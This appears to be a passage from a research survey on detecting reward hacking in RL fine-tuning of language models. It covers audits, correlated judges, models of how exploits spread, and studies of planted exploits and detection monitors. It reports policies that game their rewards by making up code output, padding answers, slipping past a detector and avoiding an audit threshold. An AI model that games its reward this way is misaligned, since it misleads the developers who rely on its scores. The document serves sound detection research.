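In the targeted condition, the code audited a response whenever the training reward model scored it much higher than a second reward model did. This gave the highest win rate of any partial audit but used more audits than planned, because the two reward models disagreed more as the policy drifted. Per thousand audits, targeted and random selection raised the win rate by about the same amount, 0.26 and 0.28 points. With targeted audits, there was also a 3.7% excess of responses just below the audit threshold, compared with 0.1% with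 random audits, as expected if the policy had begun to avoid the threshold. The interval for the difference just includes zero, so I wouldn't put much weight on it yet, though random audits have no threshold for the policy to avoid.

These audits were calls to reward models. A run produced 307,200 responses, so auditing 5% of them took 15,360 checks. Few developers could pay people to do that many, so the choice of automated judge matters a great deal.

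### Evaluators that share errors

A held-out reward model is the simplest automated check. The developer splits the human comparisons in two, trains a reward model on each half, uses one for PPO and keeps the other for scoring. If the two reward curves separate, the policy has probably found an error that only the first model makes. If they rise together, the policy may have improved, or it may have found an error that both models make. For example, if the labellers never checked release dates, neither half of the comparisons contains information about whether the dates are correct.

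Wang, Du and colleagues compared two reward models, one built on Qwen and one on Llama, that were matched for accuracy and trained on comparisons from the same pool. They asked the policies factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. Both reward models gave nearly the same scores to responses that adopted the wrong answer as to responses that didn't, so neither would have been useful as a check on the other. The differences ranged from −0.21 to +0.18 standard deviations, while the gold score was 0.40 to 1.43 lower for the responses that adopted the wrong answer.

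The two reward models differed more on invented facts. When the policies from before reinforcement learning answered questions about nonexistent studies and laws, the Qwen reward model scored made-up details 0.46 to 0.73 standard deviations higher than honest uncertainty. For the Llama model, the gap ranged from 0.00 to 0.56. A second reward model can therefore expose some errors, but training on the lower of the two scores reduced the win rate to 61.4%, below that of the run with no audits.

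Building the reward model on a different base model from the policy's seems to help only a little. Reward models scored responses from their own model family about 0.1 standard deviations too high, but policies didn't exploit a related reward model any more than an unrelated one.

Language models used as judges bring knowledge that the reward model may lack, such as how long banks usually hold a payment, but their mistakes overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. The overlap was substantially higher for more accurate models, and for models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that, on preference datasets, judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one. The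 results differ on how much changing providers helps, perhaps because the studies measured different tasks, but neither supports treating judges from different companies as independent.

Changing the type of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared how language models and specialised decision models grade against written criteria. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of Jev, one of the decision models. The cause could be a shared bias from training, an overly literal reading of the criteria or unstated conventions among the human raters, but the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

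Correlation quickly reduces the value of a panel. If the errors of m equally reliable judges have a pairwise correlation of r, their average is as precise as that of

m / (1 + (m − 1) r)

independent judges. At r = 0.44, nine judges count as two, which is the figure in the title of *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026). However many judges the developer adds, the panel never counts as more than 1/r, or about 2.3.

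Disagreement within the panel doesn't reveal the shared part of the error. Suppose judge j gives the score

s_j = v + e + ε_j,

where v is true quality, e is an error common to all the judges and ε_j is the judge's own. The difference between two judges is ε_j − ε_k, in which e has cancelled out. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about errors that every judge endorses. If all the judges find a wrong release date convincing, they will agree about it in both of the shop's worlds.

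This also affects how much to trust the gold reward in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*. The paper's two gold reward models agreed on 91.4% of a set of test pairs, and the two Gemma judges agreed with the gold reward on about 86%. Wang, Du and colleagues take the agreement among models from five families as support for their measure of quality. This agreement gives some support, but less than agreement among five independent measures would, and both gold models belong to the same Skywork series.

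Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Checker*, surveyed about 150 ways of checking the behaviour of robots and found that the cheaper and more readily available a check was, the less a high score revealed about the task. Signals from inside the policy were the easiest to obtain but were only indirectly related to performance. Human judgements were expensive but closest to what people wanted. The survey doesn't cover language models, but the shop's options seem to involve a similar trade-off. Entropy and KL divergence take almost no extra compute, a held-out reward model takes a little more, and a language-model judge takes more still. To check release dates, the shop would do better to use its payment records, which show when each bank released the money regardless of how convincing the response was.

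## Whether a jump followed by a flat curve separates hacking from learning

The two cases in the shop example rule out certainty, but a developer may accept a rule of thumb that is right most of the time. One candidate is to treat a reward that jumps and then stays flat as a sign of hacking. The reasoning is that a policy that finds an exploit soon uses it everywhere and then has little left to gain, while real skill builds gradually. The rule would be useful if exploits usually produced this shape and skills seldom did.

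### How a rare behaviour takes over

Suppose a share p of the policy's responses shows some behaviour, and these responses score Δ higher than the rest. In a simple model of training, each update multiplies the probability of every response by exp(η × score) and rescales the results so that they sum to one. The constant η sets the speed of learning. The odds of the behaviour, p/(1 − p), then grow by the factor exp(ηΔ) per update, so after t updates

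ln(p/(1 − p)) = ln(p₀/(1 − p₀)) + ηΔt,

where p₀ is the initial share. Differentiating both sides gives

dp/dt = ηΔp(1 − p).

The share of responses that show the behaviour follows an S-shaped logistic curve. It grows slowly while the behaviour is rare, because training has few examples to reinforce, and slows again once the behaviour is common, because few other responses remain to be replaced.

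With ηΔ = 0.05, a behaviour that starts in one response in a thousand reaches 10% of responses at about step 94, half at about step 138 and 90% at about step 182. The average proxy reward is a constant plus Δp, so it barely moves for more than 90 steps, climbs for the next 88 and then flattens, which counts as suspicious under the rule of thumb.

But the equation has no term for true quality, and the timing depends only on p₀, Δ and η. At the same ηΔ, a behaviour that starts at 1%, like the shop's apologies, makes up half of all responses by step 92, whether it is an exploit or a skill.

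Real training is messier. *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (2026), a paper on diffusion language models, uses this kind of equation, known as the replicator equation, but calls it an idealised simplification and not the literal path of policy-gradient updates. Suppose the policy has one adjustable number, the log odds of the behaviour, and training follows the ordinary gradient of the expected score. The share then changes at the rate

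dp/dt = ηΔp²(1 − p)².

With the same numbers, the behaviour takes about 20,000 updates to reach half of all responses, but only about 530 to rise from 10% to 90%. The jump is even more sudden relative to the time before it, and it still doesn't depend on quality.

The simple model has some predictive success with language models. In *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the log odds of a behaviour follow an equation of the same type, with the behaviour's advantage measured in standard deviations of reward among responses to the same prompt. The developers fitted one learning constant on a single run and used it to predict the gains they wanted in each component of the reward across 318 runs. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains. They also used the same equation and constant, with measurements from before reinforcement learning, to predict whether a given misbehaviour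 would spread or shrink under different reward functions.

### How a KL penalty changes the jump

A KL penalty limits how far the behaviour can spread. From the closed form of the ideal policy,

final odds = initial odds × exp(Δ/β).

With Δ = 1 and an initial share of 0.001, the share settles near 96% at β = 0.1 and near 13% at β = 0.2. At the higher penalty, the reward rises so little that a developer could easily overlook it.

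The penalty also slows the rise. In the simple model, the log odds approach their final value exponentially,

ln odds(t) = ln odds(0) + (Δ/β)(1 − exp(−ηβt)).

With η = 0.05 and β = 0.1, the climb from 10% to 90% takes about 355 steps, compared with 88 without the penalty. The penalty can thus make an exploit that would otherwise produce a sharp jump look like steady learning. It would slow the rise of a rare skill with the same score advantage just as much.

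### What spreads along with the reward

A policy changes in many ways at once, and some of the changes may have no effect on the score. According to Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model*, training selects a cognitive pattern in an AI system to the extent that the pattern leads to behaviour that gets the pattern selected, and the pattern's prior probability also matters. In December 2026, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* proposed Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring such pressures. It is meant to let researchers test arguments about why a trait becomes more common, which have so far been mostly qualitative.

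In the simple model, the pressure on a trait fits in one line. Let s be any number that describes a response, such as its length, or 1 if it contains an apology and 0 if not. Then

d E[s]/dt = η Cov(s, r),

where r is the proxy reward. The average of s rises if responses with more of the trait tend to score higher. Replacing s with the proxy reward itself gives η Var(r), so the slope of the reward curve is again proportional to the variance of the scores. Replacing it with true quality v gives η Cov(v, r). A developer sees the first of these slopes and wants to know the second. The variance is never negative, so in this model the reward can only rise or stay level, but the covariance can have either sign at any point of the rise.

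A trait can therefore spread even if the reward model ignores it, as long as it tends to appear in the same responses as something that scores well. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies this with the Price equation, a formula from population genetics that relates a trait's spread to such a covariance. One experiment used GRPO to train a small policy with a finite list of actions. The reward function stayed the same, and only the trait's initial prevalence and its correlation with rewarded quality varied. The trait followed different paths in different settings, and the Price equation tracked them very well. When no action displayed the trait at the start, it couldn't spread, however well it would have correlated with reward.

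The slope η Var(r) also helps explain why some hacked runs never flatten. The average follows the logistic curve if responses have only two possible scores, but if the scores are normally distributed, multiplying each probability by exp(η × score) shifts the distribution upwards without changing its variance. The average then climbs in a straight line until better responses run out. An exploit that comes in degrees, such as padding, may behave more like the normal case. That would fit Fu and colleagues' unshaped PPO run on Gemma2-2B, in which the proxy reward kept rising while the win rate collapsed.

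### Other reasons for a flat curve

Several causes can flatten the proxy reward whether or not the policy has found an exploit. A developer can check for each using a saved checkpoint.

| Cause | Why the reward stops rising | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded reward | Responses already score close to the maximum | Compare the average with the highest possible score |
| KL penalty | A higher score would cost as much in penalty as it gained | Continue with a smaller β |
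| Lost entropy | The policy no longer produces alternatives | Sample many responses to a few fixed prompts and compare them |
| Decayed learning rate | Updates are too small to change much | Continue with the earlier learning rate |
| Uniform scores | Responses to the same prompt all score alike, so none has an advantage | Log the share of prompts with no spread in scores |
| Limit of ability | The policy never produces anything better | Draw a few hundred responses per prompt and look at the best |

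The learning rate is easy to overlook because its schedule is fixed before training begins. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) lowered it along a cosine curve over 500 steps, so by step 400 it had fallen to about a tenth of its peak. A behaviour that would take 88 steps to rise from 10% to 90% early in training would then take about 880, even if the rate fell no further.

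Uniform scores are a normal result of success when a verifier gives only 0 or 1. With four responses per prompt, all four get the same score about 66% of the time at a pass rate of 90%, and about 96% of the time at a pass rate of 99%. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, notes that groups with identical scores are common even when the verifier is correct.

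None of these checks can rule out reward hacking. An exploit that earns the maximum score can bring the reward to its ceiling, make the scores uniform and reduce entropy, so the developer may find three seemingly harmless causes of a plateau that all result from the exploit.

### Ordinary runs with the same shape

Ghosh, Nimmaturi and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable GRPO*, treat the slow-fast-slow curve as normal. They model the average reward as a weight on a spring that moves against friction. Let e be the distance between the reward and its final level. Then

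M ë + C ė + K e = noise,

where K is the pull towards the final level, C is the friction and M is the inertia, which comes partly from the optimiser's momentum. When friction dominates, the reward approaches its final level exponentially. Inertia adds a slow start. Ghosh and colleagues fitted the resulting curve to the training reward of three models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with two group sizes. The fits had an R² of at least 0.91.

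This is weaker evidence for the spring model than it may seem, because many formulas fit a smooth rising curve well. A logistic curve also starts slowly, but for a different reason, and the length of the slow start can help distinguish the two. With a momentum coefficient of 0.9 and no delay between sampling and updating, the spring model's inertia fades within about ten updates, whereas the rare behaviour in the earlier example took 94 updates to reach 10%. A long slow start before the jump therefore suggests that a rare behaviour became common, but that behaviour could be a skill or an exploit.

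Real gains can also be very large. Gupta and Joshi describe a PPO experiment in which Lv and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with a rule-based verifier. They reversed the rewards on 40% of the training questions, so that wrong answers to those questions earned 1 and right answers earned 0. The policy still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. If training accuracy matched benchmark accuracy, the average proxy reward would have risen only from about 0.41 to 0.54, and the reward curve would not have shown most of the improvement.

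Egashira and colleagues ran an experiment in which acceptance could rise quickly without the verifier accepting wrong answers. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B on decimal sums, with a verifier that rejected every response a language detector classified as English. The verifier rejected nearly all correct answers at first, but that share fell quickly as the policies learned to get past the detector. Qwen answered in Chinese, while OLMo inserted repetitive English words that the detector failed to recognise as English. Both policies still had to give correct sums, but only Qwen followed the language rule.

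### Runs with planted exploits

In their main experiments, Egashira and colleagues used the same two models and the same kind of sums, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained the models with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, using a program as the verifier to check each answer. With an accurate verifier, the models went from about 20% correct to about 90%. They then made the verifier accept certain wrong answers, so they could track both the proxy reward and the true reward.

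Egashira and colleagues use "plateau" for a run in which true correctness rises and then settles below the level of a clean run. Gupta and Joshi use it for a run in which the true reward stalls while the proxy rises. The proxy reward can climb during a plateau in either sense, so the two papers' counts of plateaus are not evidence for a rule about flat reward curves. Gupta and Joshi's table includes such a case, in which a logic checker's reward and the true reward diverged from about step 250.

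When the verifier accepted answers close to the right one, it was accepting nearly all wrong answers by about step 50. Almost every response then earned full reward, so the model had little left to learn from, and true correctness stalled. The reward curve jumped and flattened because of an exploit, so the rule of thumb would have been right in this case.

Two other versions gave full reward to any response that contained a particular word. With "Certainly", the policy added the word at the start and mostly kept reasoning properly. With "python", it wrote imitation code and made up the output, for example −33.054 where the correct answer was 79.637. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, final accuracy was 85.6% in the clean run, 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python". A proxy reward near its maximum could therefore accompany either a moderate loss of accuracy or almost total failure.

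To find out what makes the difference, Egashira and colleagues defined the *conditional advantage* of a trigger t,

C(t) = (1/|S_t|) Σ A*(y), summed over the responses y in S_t,

where S_t is the set of responses that contain the trigger and A* is a response's advantage under a correct verifier. If half of the responses to a question are right, a right one has an advantage of +1 and a wrong one −1. A trigger that appears in right answers three quarters of the time then has C = 0.5.

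They measured this for many three-token phrases in 10,240 responses from the untrained model, and ran training with different phrases as triggers. Frequent phrases led to collapse if their conditional advantage was negative, and usually to a stall if it was positive. Rare phrases with a positive conditional advantage could also spread and cause a stall, while those with a negative one became rarer and did no harm. Initial frequency and conditional advantage together predicted the damage, but computing conditional advantage requires a correct verifier.

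The simple selection model predicts that the rare harmful phrases should have spread, because every response containing one earned full reward and so gave the phrases a positive score advantage. They did not spread, probably because responses share parameters. Training also reinforced correct answers, which seldom contained these phrases, and this may have lowered the phrases' probability faster than their own rewards raised it.

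The verifier's initial error rate poorly predicted how training would end. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of accepted wrong answers by allowing errors on only one side of the correct sum. The verifier then made fewer errors at the start, but training ended worse, especially for OLMo. The one-sided reward probably taught the policy to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

In the runs that had stalled, using a correct verifier on one step in ten was mostly enough to restore learning, though more slowly than in a clean run. With the "python" trigger, it took one step in two to prevent collapse. In most cases the flawed verifier still ended up accepting every wrong answer, because the policy kept using the trigger while also learning to get the sums right. True quality can therefore keep improving even as the policy fully adopts an exploit.

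Planted errors may be easier to exploit than natural ones. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) draws this distinction and studies wrong programs that an existing test suite accepts. Gupta and Joshi's survey includes an experiment with leaky unit tests of this kind. The leak inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but left the model no worse at programming, with held-out accuracy changing by only 0.20.

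### Why the initial rate does not fix the onset

The simple model gives a formula for the step at which half of all responses show a behaviour,

t₅₀ = ln((1 − p₀)/p₀) / (ηΔ).

An exploit that starts at 1% should take over at step 92, and one that starts at 0.1% should do so at step 138. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) tested whether the initial rate alone can predict the onset, which they define as the first step at which at least half of the sampled responses hack. They trained Qwen3 models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters with GRPO on programming problems, in 325 runs with 33 combinations of settings. In some runs the policy could supply its own test function, and in others it could hard-code answers to example tests in the prompt.

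A policy with a higher initial hacking rate sometimes took much longer to reach the onset than one that hardly hacked at first. Even with the same initial policy, the onset changed with the order of the prompts, the learning rate and the number of responses per prompt. It also varied between repeated runs with identical settings.

One weakness of the simple model is that Δ does not stay constant. In these runs, code that compiled earned 0.5, and passing either the real tests or the loophole's weaker check earned another 3. A hacked solution and an honest one could both earn 3.5. If every response compiles and a share a of the non-hacking responses are correct, the exploit's advantage over them is

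Δ = 3(1 − a).

This is 2.4 when a is 20% and 0.6 when it is 80%, so the policy gains most from hacking on the problems it is least able to solve. That may explain why putting easy problems first led to an earlier onset of hacking than many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order concentrates hard problems late in training, when correct solutions are too rare to compete with an exploit the policy has already found.

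Chance also matters, because training can reinforce only the responses it samples. If an exploit has a probability of 0.1%, a group of 16 responses to one prompt contains it 1.6% of the time, and a group of 64 contains it 6.2% of the time. Deng and colleagues found that sampling more responses per prompt could make the onset earlier.

When an honest solution and a hacked one earn equal rewards, the simple model keeps their ratio at its initial value, but ordinary gradient ascent on the policy's logits makes the more common one even more dominant. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes such effects as "rich-get-richer dynamics". The reward can reach the same ceiling of 3.5 whichever behaviour dominates.

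SimHack is a simulator that accounts for these effects. For each prompt, it tracks the probabilities of a correct response, a hack and anything else, and it learns how rewarding a response to one prompt changes behaviour on the others. Deng and colleagues fitted it to ten runs of the smaller model and used it to predict the onset for eight new settings with the larger one. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average, compared with 23.5% for an estimate from five real runs with the target settings.

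They then used the simulator to choose four orders for the training prompts. In real runs, the onset came 96.6% later on average than with four standard orders, and accuracy before the onset was slightly higher. This result is much more useful than any reading of the reward curve. But fitting the simulator requires labels for correct and hacked responses, which came from hidden tests and a hack detector and couldn't have been derived from the rewards alone.

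### Comparing training progress with held-out progress

Ghosh and colleagues propose several diagnostics for failures that look alike on a reward curve. The sign of reward hacking is that training and evaluation results diverge. A developer can check for this by plotting a held-out measure of quality against the proxy reward, with one point per checkpoint.

The plot removes the timing of the jump, which is the part that misleads. If one behaviour accounts for both changes, the proxy reward is R = R₀ + Δp and the held-out measure is Q = Q₀ + qp, where q is the behaviour's effect on quality. Eliminating p gives

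Q − Q₀ = (q/Δ)(R − R₀).

The points lie on a straight line whether the behaviour spread in 50 steps or 5,000. The line rises for a skill, stays level for a harmless exploit and falls for a harmful one. If the policy first learns and then hacks, the line bends. For a skill, both measures level off together. Plotting actual gains in quality matters because dividing each measure by its own final gain would make an improvement of one percentage point look the same as one of forty.

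The second measure has to be able to distinguish hacking from learning, so scoring new prompts with the same reward model would not work. A separate maths benchmark with reliable answers would have exposed the "python" exploit, unless its checker also accepted every response containing that word.

The reward curve can reduce the work this test takes by showing which checkpoints to compare. A developer who sees a jump can audit responses to the same prompts from just before and just after it. With 200 responses from each checkpoint and about half of them good, the difference in the share of good responses has a 95% margin of error of roughly ten percentage points. That is precise enough to detect a shift to mostly useless apologies. Detecting a small loss in quality, or an exploit confined to one topic, would take more audits or better-chosen prompts.

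### An experiment that would settle the rule's worth

The rule of thumb could still help if a jump followed by a flat curve were more common in hacked runs than in clean ones. Suppose 60% of hacked runs and 30% of clean runs have this shape, and a developer thinks 20% of runs involve hacking. Seeing the shape would raise the probability of hacking from 20% to 33%, which would be a reason to audit sooner but hardly a reason to stop the run. If the two rates were equal, seeing the shape would not change the probability. None of the studies above reports either rate.

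Measuring them would take a few hundred PPO runs against learned reward models, with different model sizes, KL penalties and random seeds. Judges independent of the training reward would decide which runs involved hacking, without seeing the curves. The experimenters would also have to define the shape in advance. They might require that at least half of the total gain in proxy reward falls within a tenth of the run and that the last third adds less than 5%. In a 500-step run, the logistic example meets this definition without a KL penalty but not with β = 0.1, where the fastest 50 steps bring only about 22% of the gain. The experimenters would therefore have to report the results separately for each penalty.

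Some of the clean runs need to be ones where the policy learns a rare but useful skill, or the experiment would only compare sudden exploits with gradual learning. Planting a skill and an exploit with the same initial frequency and score advantage would be a good check on the method, because their reward curves should be indistinguishable. In runs without planted behaviours, exploits may tend to have larger score advantages than skills, so the rule's practical value has to be measured on those runs.

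A first estimate might be possible without new training, using the SimHack dataset, which Deng and colleagues plan to release. It contains the rewards and hacking labels for every step of 325 runs, so researchers could use it to test whether the shape of the reward curve predicts hacking at all. The runs use GRPO with programmatic tests, so the results wouldn't establish whether the same holds for PPO with a learned reward model.

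## How well the warning signs do when true quality is known

No one has yet measured the hit rate or false-alarm rate of the rule that a jump followed by a flat reward curve indicates hacking. Researchers have tested other warning signs in runs where they logged a measure of true quality alongside the proxy reward. How well those signs worked depended largely on how much the exploit changed the text of the responses.

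### Exploits that change the length

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B with GRPO to answer yes-or-no legal questions. The reward came from a hand-written formula that counted citations, legal jargon and words but ignored whether the answer was right. This proxy reward climbed steadily from about −0.5 to 1.7, while the average response grew from 136 tokens to about 250, close to the 256-token limit. On 320 test questions, accuracy fell from 50.0% to 7.2%. Nearly all of the loss came from missing answers, as the share of responses with a properly formatted answer fell from 90.0% to 10.9%.

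The responses were probably cut off before the answer, because the model had to put it on the last line and the reward formula favored responses longer than the limit allowed. Sahoo and Shenk can't rule out that the policy also learned to avoid committing to an answer. Either way, plotting response length or reading a handful of responses would have exposed the problem. A rule that looks for sudden jumps would have missed it, because the reward rose gradually.

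Their measure of true reward would also have shown little of the drop in accuracy. It gave 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. Before training, 50.0% of the test answers were right and 40.0% were wrong, for an average of 0.10. Afterwards, 7.2% were right and 3.7% were wrong, for an average of 0.035. Accuracy fell by 43 percentage points, but the measure fell by less than 0.07. A developer who plots a held-out measure against the proxy reward needs to check how it treats missing answers.

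The model trained in this run may also have cited nonexistent cases, an error that can't be detected from length. Sahoo and Shenk extracted the case names it cited and found that all of them had a plausible form, but confirming that the cases exist would require searching a case database.

### Exploits that change the wording

To study subtler exploits, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases in a language-model judge. Their test environment, CHERRL, uses the reward

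r = J + 0.5 b,

where J is the score from an ordinary judge and b is 1 if a second judge finds the planted feature in the response, and 0 otherwise. J serves as the measure of true quality, although it comes from a language model with biases of its own.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks, and on HealthBench, a set of health questions. Each run had one planted bias, toward particular words, self-praise, a fixed output format or a tone marked by blessing phrases. Six of the eight runs ended in hacking. The tone bias on VerInstruct and the format bias on HealthBench did not lead to hacking, perhaps because the model seldom produced those features there.

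Wang and colleagues dated the onset of reward hacking to the first step at which two smoothed measures both passed their thresholds: the average gap between r and J, and the share of top-scoring responses that contained the planted feature. They tried twelve pairs of thresholds, took the most common result and reported the full range in brackets.

| Run | Onset | Estimate by the detection agent | Estimate by the reasoning monitor |
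|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct, words | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 169 |
| VerInstruct, format | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 283 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 332 |
| HealthBench, tone | 68 (68–79) | 75 | Missed |
| HealthBench, words | 91 (91–95) | 86 | Missed |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 454 | Missed |

The detection agent, RHDA, is a language model with tools for searching a training log. It could read the prompts, responses, proxy scores and grading criteria, but not J or b. In successful runs, it compared early and late responses, identified a possible shortcut, counted how often the shortcut appeared at different steps, and then searched the steps around the rise more closely. One run cost about five cents.

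The *reasoning monitor* used the same underlying model but saw only three responses, with their reasoning, at each of 16 steps, and had no tools for comparing them. It missed all three HealthBench exploits, and adding the proxy scores didn't help. In one of those runs, the exploit was a closing phrase such as "feel free", which looks harmless in a single response but becomes suspicious when its frequency climbs over a few dozen steps. A developer can easily count recurring phrases across checkpoints, which seems more useful for detecting this kind of exploit than re-examining the reward curve.

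But the agent read complete logs after training had finished, so its estimate of step 454 doesn't show that it could have raised an alarm at that step. When Wang and colleagues limited the number of tool calls, the agent often dated the onset much too late, after the exploit had become obvious.

The comparison also used only the six hacked runs, so it provides no false-alarm rate. Some of the errors suggest that false alarms could be common. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, running on a Haiku model, dated the planted HealthBench self-praise exploit to step 158, about 300 steps before it took hold, because responses were getting longer. The same growth in length might have set off a false alarm in a clean run.

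How early a shortcut took hold depended on how strongly it was associated with good work. Wang and colleagues measured this association over the first 60 training steps by dividing the odds of finding the shortcut in successful responses by the odds of finding it in the rest. The ratio was between 0.53 and 0.57 for self-praise, which took hold only after step 450, and between 0.91 and 1.09 for the shortcuts that took hold by step 116. Egashira and colleagues' conditional advantage measures a similar relationship, and both methods require a trusted score.

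After the onset, the planted feature became at least 40% more common within 100 steps in every run except the one with the format bias. In that run, the feature took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of top-scoring responses. Qwen3-4B could produce the required format only 66% of the time when asked to, compared with at least 95% for the other features. An exploit that the policy often fails to carry out can therefore spread gradually, without the sudden rise of the logistic curve. Raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 hardly affected the pace, whereas in the simple model a larger score advantage speeds up the spread. GRPO's rescaling of scores within each group may explain the difference.

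The damage was also easy to underestimate. Qwen3-4B scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training, 47.4 after training without a planted bias, and 44.4 after training with the word bias. A developer who compared the biased model only with its starting point would have seen an improvement, and would have needed a run without the bias to notice the loss.

### Exploits that require counting the right thing

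In CHERRL, another language model stood in for true quality. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, used a task in which a program can compute true quality exactly. The model has to explain why an access policy allowed or blocked a request. The policy's decisions depend on ten features, such as the user's role and the tool requested, which have 124,416 possible combinations. A program can check them all and list every minimal set of features that settles a decision. It then scores an explanation on whether it cites the features that matter and leaves out the rest.

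They trained Qwen3-4B for 150 steps using REINFORCE with GRPO's within-group comparison. Each configuration used a different reward, and most of the rewards were deliberately flawed. The exact program scored every response but affected training only in the control runs. All fifteen runs started from a true score of 0.731, and the two controls reached 0.838 and 0.905. The table shows five of the other runs.

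| Training reward | Final proxy reward | Final true score | Features cited | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge | 1.000 | 0.865 | 5.3, then 4.2 | 70, then 51 |
| Correct decision only | 1.000 | 0.714 | 6.2, then 4.6 | 73, then 54 |
| Relevant features found, no penalty for extras | 1.000 | 0.692 | 6.1, then 7.4 | 70, then 60 |
| Cited features suffice for the decision | 1.000 | 0.667 | 6.0, then 7.5 | 65, then 57 |
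| Exact score for an out-of-date policy | 0.619 | 0.875 | 5.0, then 3.3 | 62, then 41 |

The final proxy reward indicates very little about what the policy learned. The first four runs all ended with the same proxy reward. In the run with the language-model judge, the explanations improved about as much as in the control runs. In the run that rewarded correct decisions, nearly every response already earned the maximum reward, so 137 of the 150 steps provided no learning signal and the true score drifted slightly. In the other two, the policy learned to pad its explanations with irrelevant features. The fifth run, which used an out-of-date policy, had by far the lowest proxy reward of the five and the highest true score.

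Response length would have misled a developer here, because the padded explanations became shorter. The number of cited features revealed the padding within the first third of training. Arunkumar and colleagues knew to count cited features because they had predicted this pattern from correlational data before the run.

They also tested the rewards before training. For each one, they measured the *selection error*, the probability that it prefers the worse of two explanations, with ties counting as half. It was 0.504 for the reward that checked only the decision, about the same as tossing a coin, and 0.208 for the one that checked only sufficiency. In the first set of runs, the loss of true score relative to the control was roughly

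loss ≈ k × s × u,

where s is the selection error measured on the training policies and u is the share of steps that provided a learning signal. The constant k was 1.81 for rewards that overrated explanations on average and 0.77 for those that underrated them. With s = 0.2 and u = 0.5, the predicted losses are 0.18 and 0.08.

The formula's constants did not carry over to a second implementation. Rewarding sufficiency still lowered the true score in all ten replication runs, and by more than two standard errors in seven of them. But the drops ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original experiment, and several attempts to explain the difference failed. A test before training may therefore show what kind of failure to expect, but not how severe it will be.

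The shop could run a similar test without an exact program. Its staff could write a clear explanation and an empty apology for each of fifty common complaints, then check which one the reward model scores higher. They would find the problem with apologies before running PPO. The test would cover only mistakes the staff thought to include, so it would miss wrong release dates unless they included some.

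### Hacking on some prompts but not others

The experiments described so far used GRPO or a closely related algorithm, and the reward came from a formula, a language model or a program. Abahana (2026), in *When RLHF Fails*, studied PPO with a learned reward model, although the policies were only about the size of GPT-2. Two language models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated the helpfulness of responses to 64 prompts on a scale of 1 to 10.

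Abahana compared responses to the same prompt at successive checkpoints and classified each change by which way the proxy reward and the first judge's rating moved. The last column of the table covers 256 of these changes in *aggressive PPO*, which had no KL penalty.

| Proxy reward | Judge's rating | Label | Transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Stable alignment | 26 |
| Rises | Falls | Reward hacking | 37 |
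| Falls | Falls | Optimisation collapse | 27 |
| Falls | Rises | Proxy under-alignment | 30 |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Conservative stagnation | 10 |
| Any other combination | | Mixed or ambiguous | 126 |

A separate label, *evaluator gaming*, marks transitions in which the two judges' ratings moved in opposite directions.

Reward hacking made up 14.45% of the transitions in aggressive PPO, with a 95% interval from 10.16% to 18.75%. In one example from a related run, the model first answered a question about tax software by naming TurboTax and H&R Block. Two hundred steps later, it recommended "UberTax" and "LyftTax". The proxy reward rose slightly, while the judges' ratings fell from 6 and 7 to 2 and 4.

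Many of the other cases may be noise. Both scores moved in 120 of the transitions, with the proxy reward rising in 63 and the judge's rating falling in 64. If the two scores had been unrelated, about 34 transitions would have counted as reward hacking (63 × 64 / 120), and Abahana observed 37. Each judge also rated each response only once. The figures show that the proxy reward had little to do with the judge's rating, but they are weak evidence that PPO was making responses worse.

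In 3 of 12 settings, changes between checkpoints counted as reward hacking on some individual prompts but never in the averages over all 64 prompts. One of these was a PPO run with a KL penalty of 0.03, where 9.4% of the transitions for single prompts were labeled reward hacking. In aggressive PPO between steps 600 and 1,000, the average proxy reward fell and the average rating rose, but on 18.8% of the prompts the proxy reward rose and the rating fell. The 3 in 12 proportion is uncertain, with an interval from 0% to 50%, and noise in single ratings would create some such mismatches by itself. Even so, the averages can't rule out a failure on particular kinds of prompt.

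Abahana also trained a logistic regression to predict which prompts would show reward hacking at the next checkpoint. Its inputs were the current proxy reward, both judges' ratings, the reward model's uncertainty, KL divergence, response length and measures of variety and repetition. The regression reached a ROC-AUC of 0.821, which means that it gives a random transition between checkpoints with hacking a higher risk than a random one without hacking 82.1% of the time.

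The result looks less impressive to someone who has to review the alarms, because five out of six were false. The reported figures correspond to a test set of 576 transitions, of which 38 (6.6%) involved hacking. The model raised 180 alarms, of which 30 were correct and 150 were false, and it missed eight cases. It still saves work, since 180 transitions picked at random would have included only about 12 cases. Its average precision, which measures how well the true cases rise to the top of a ranked list, was 0.256, compared with about 0.066 for a random order.

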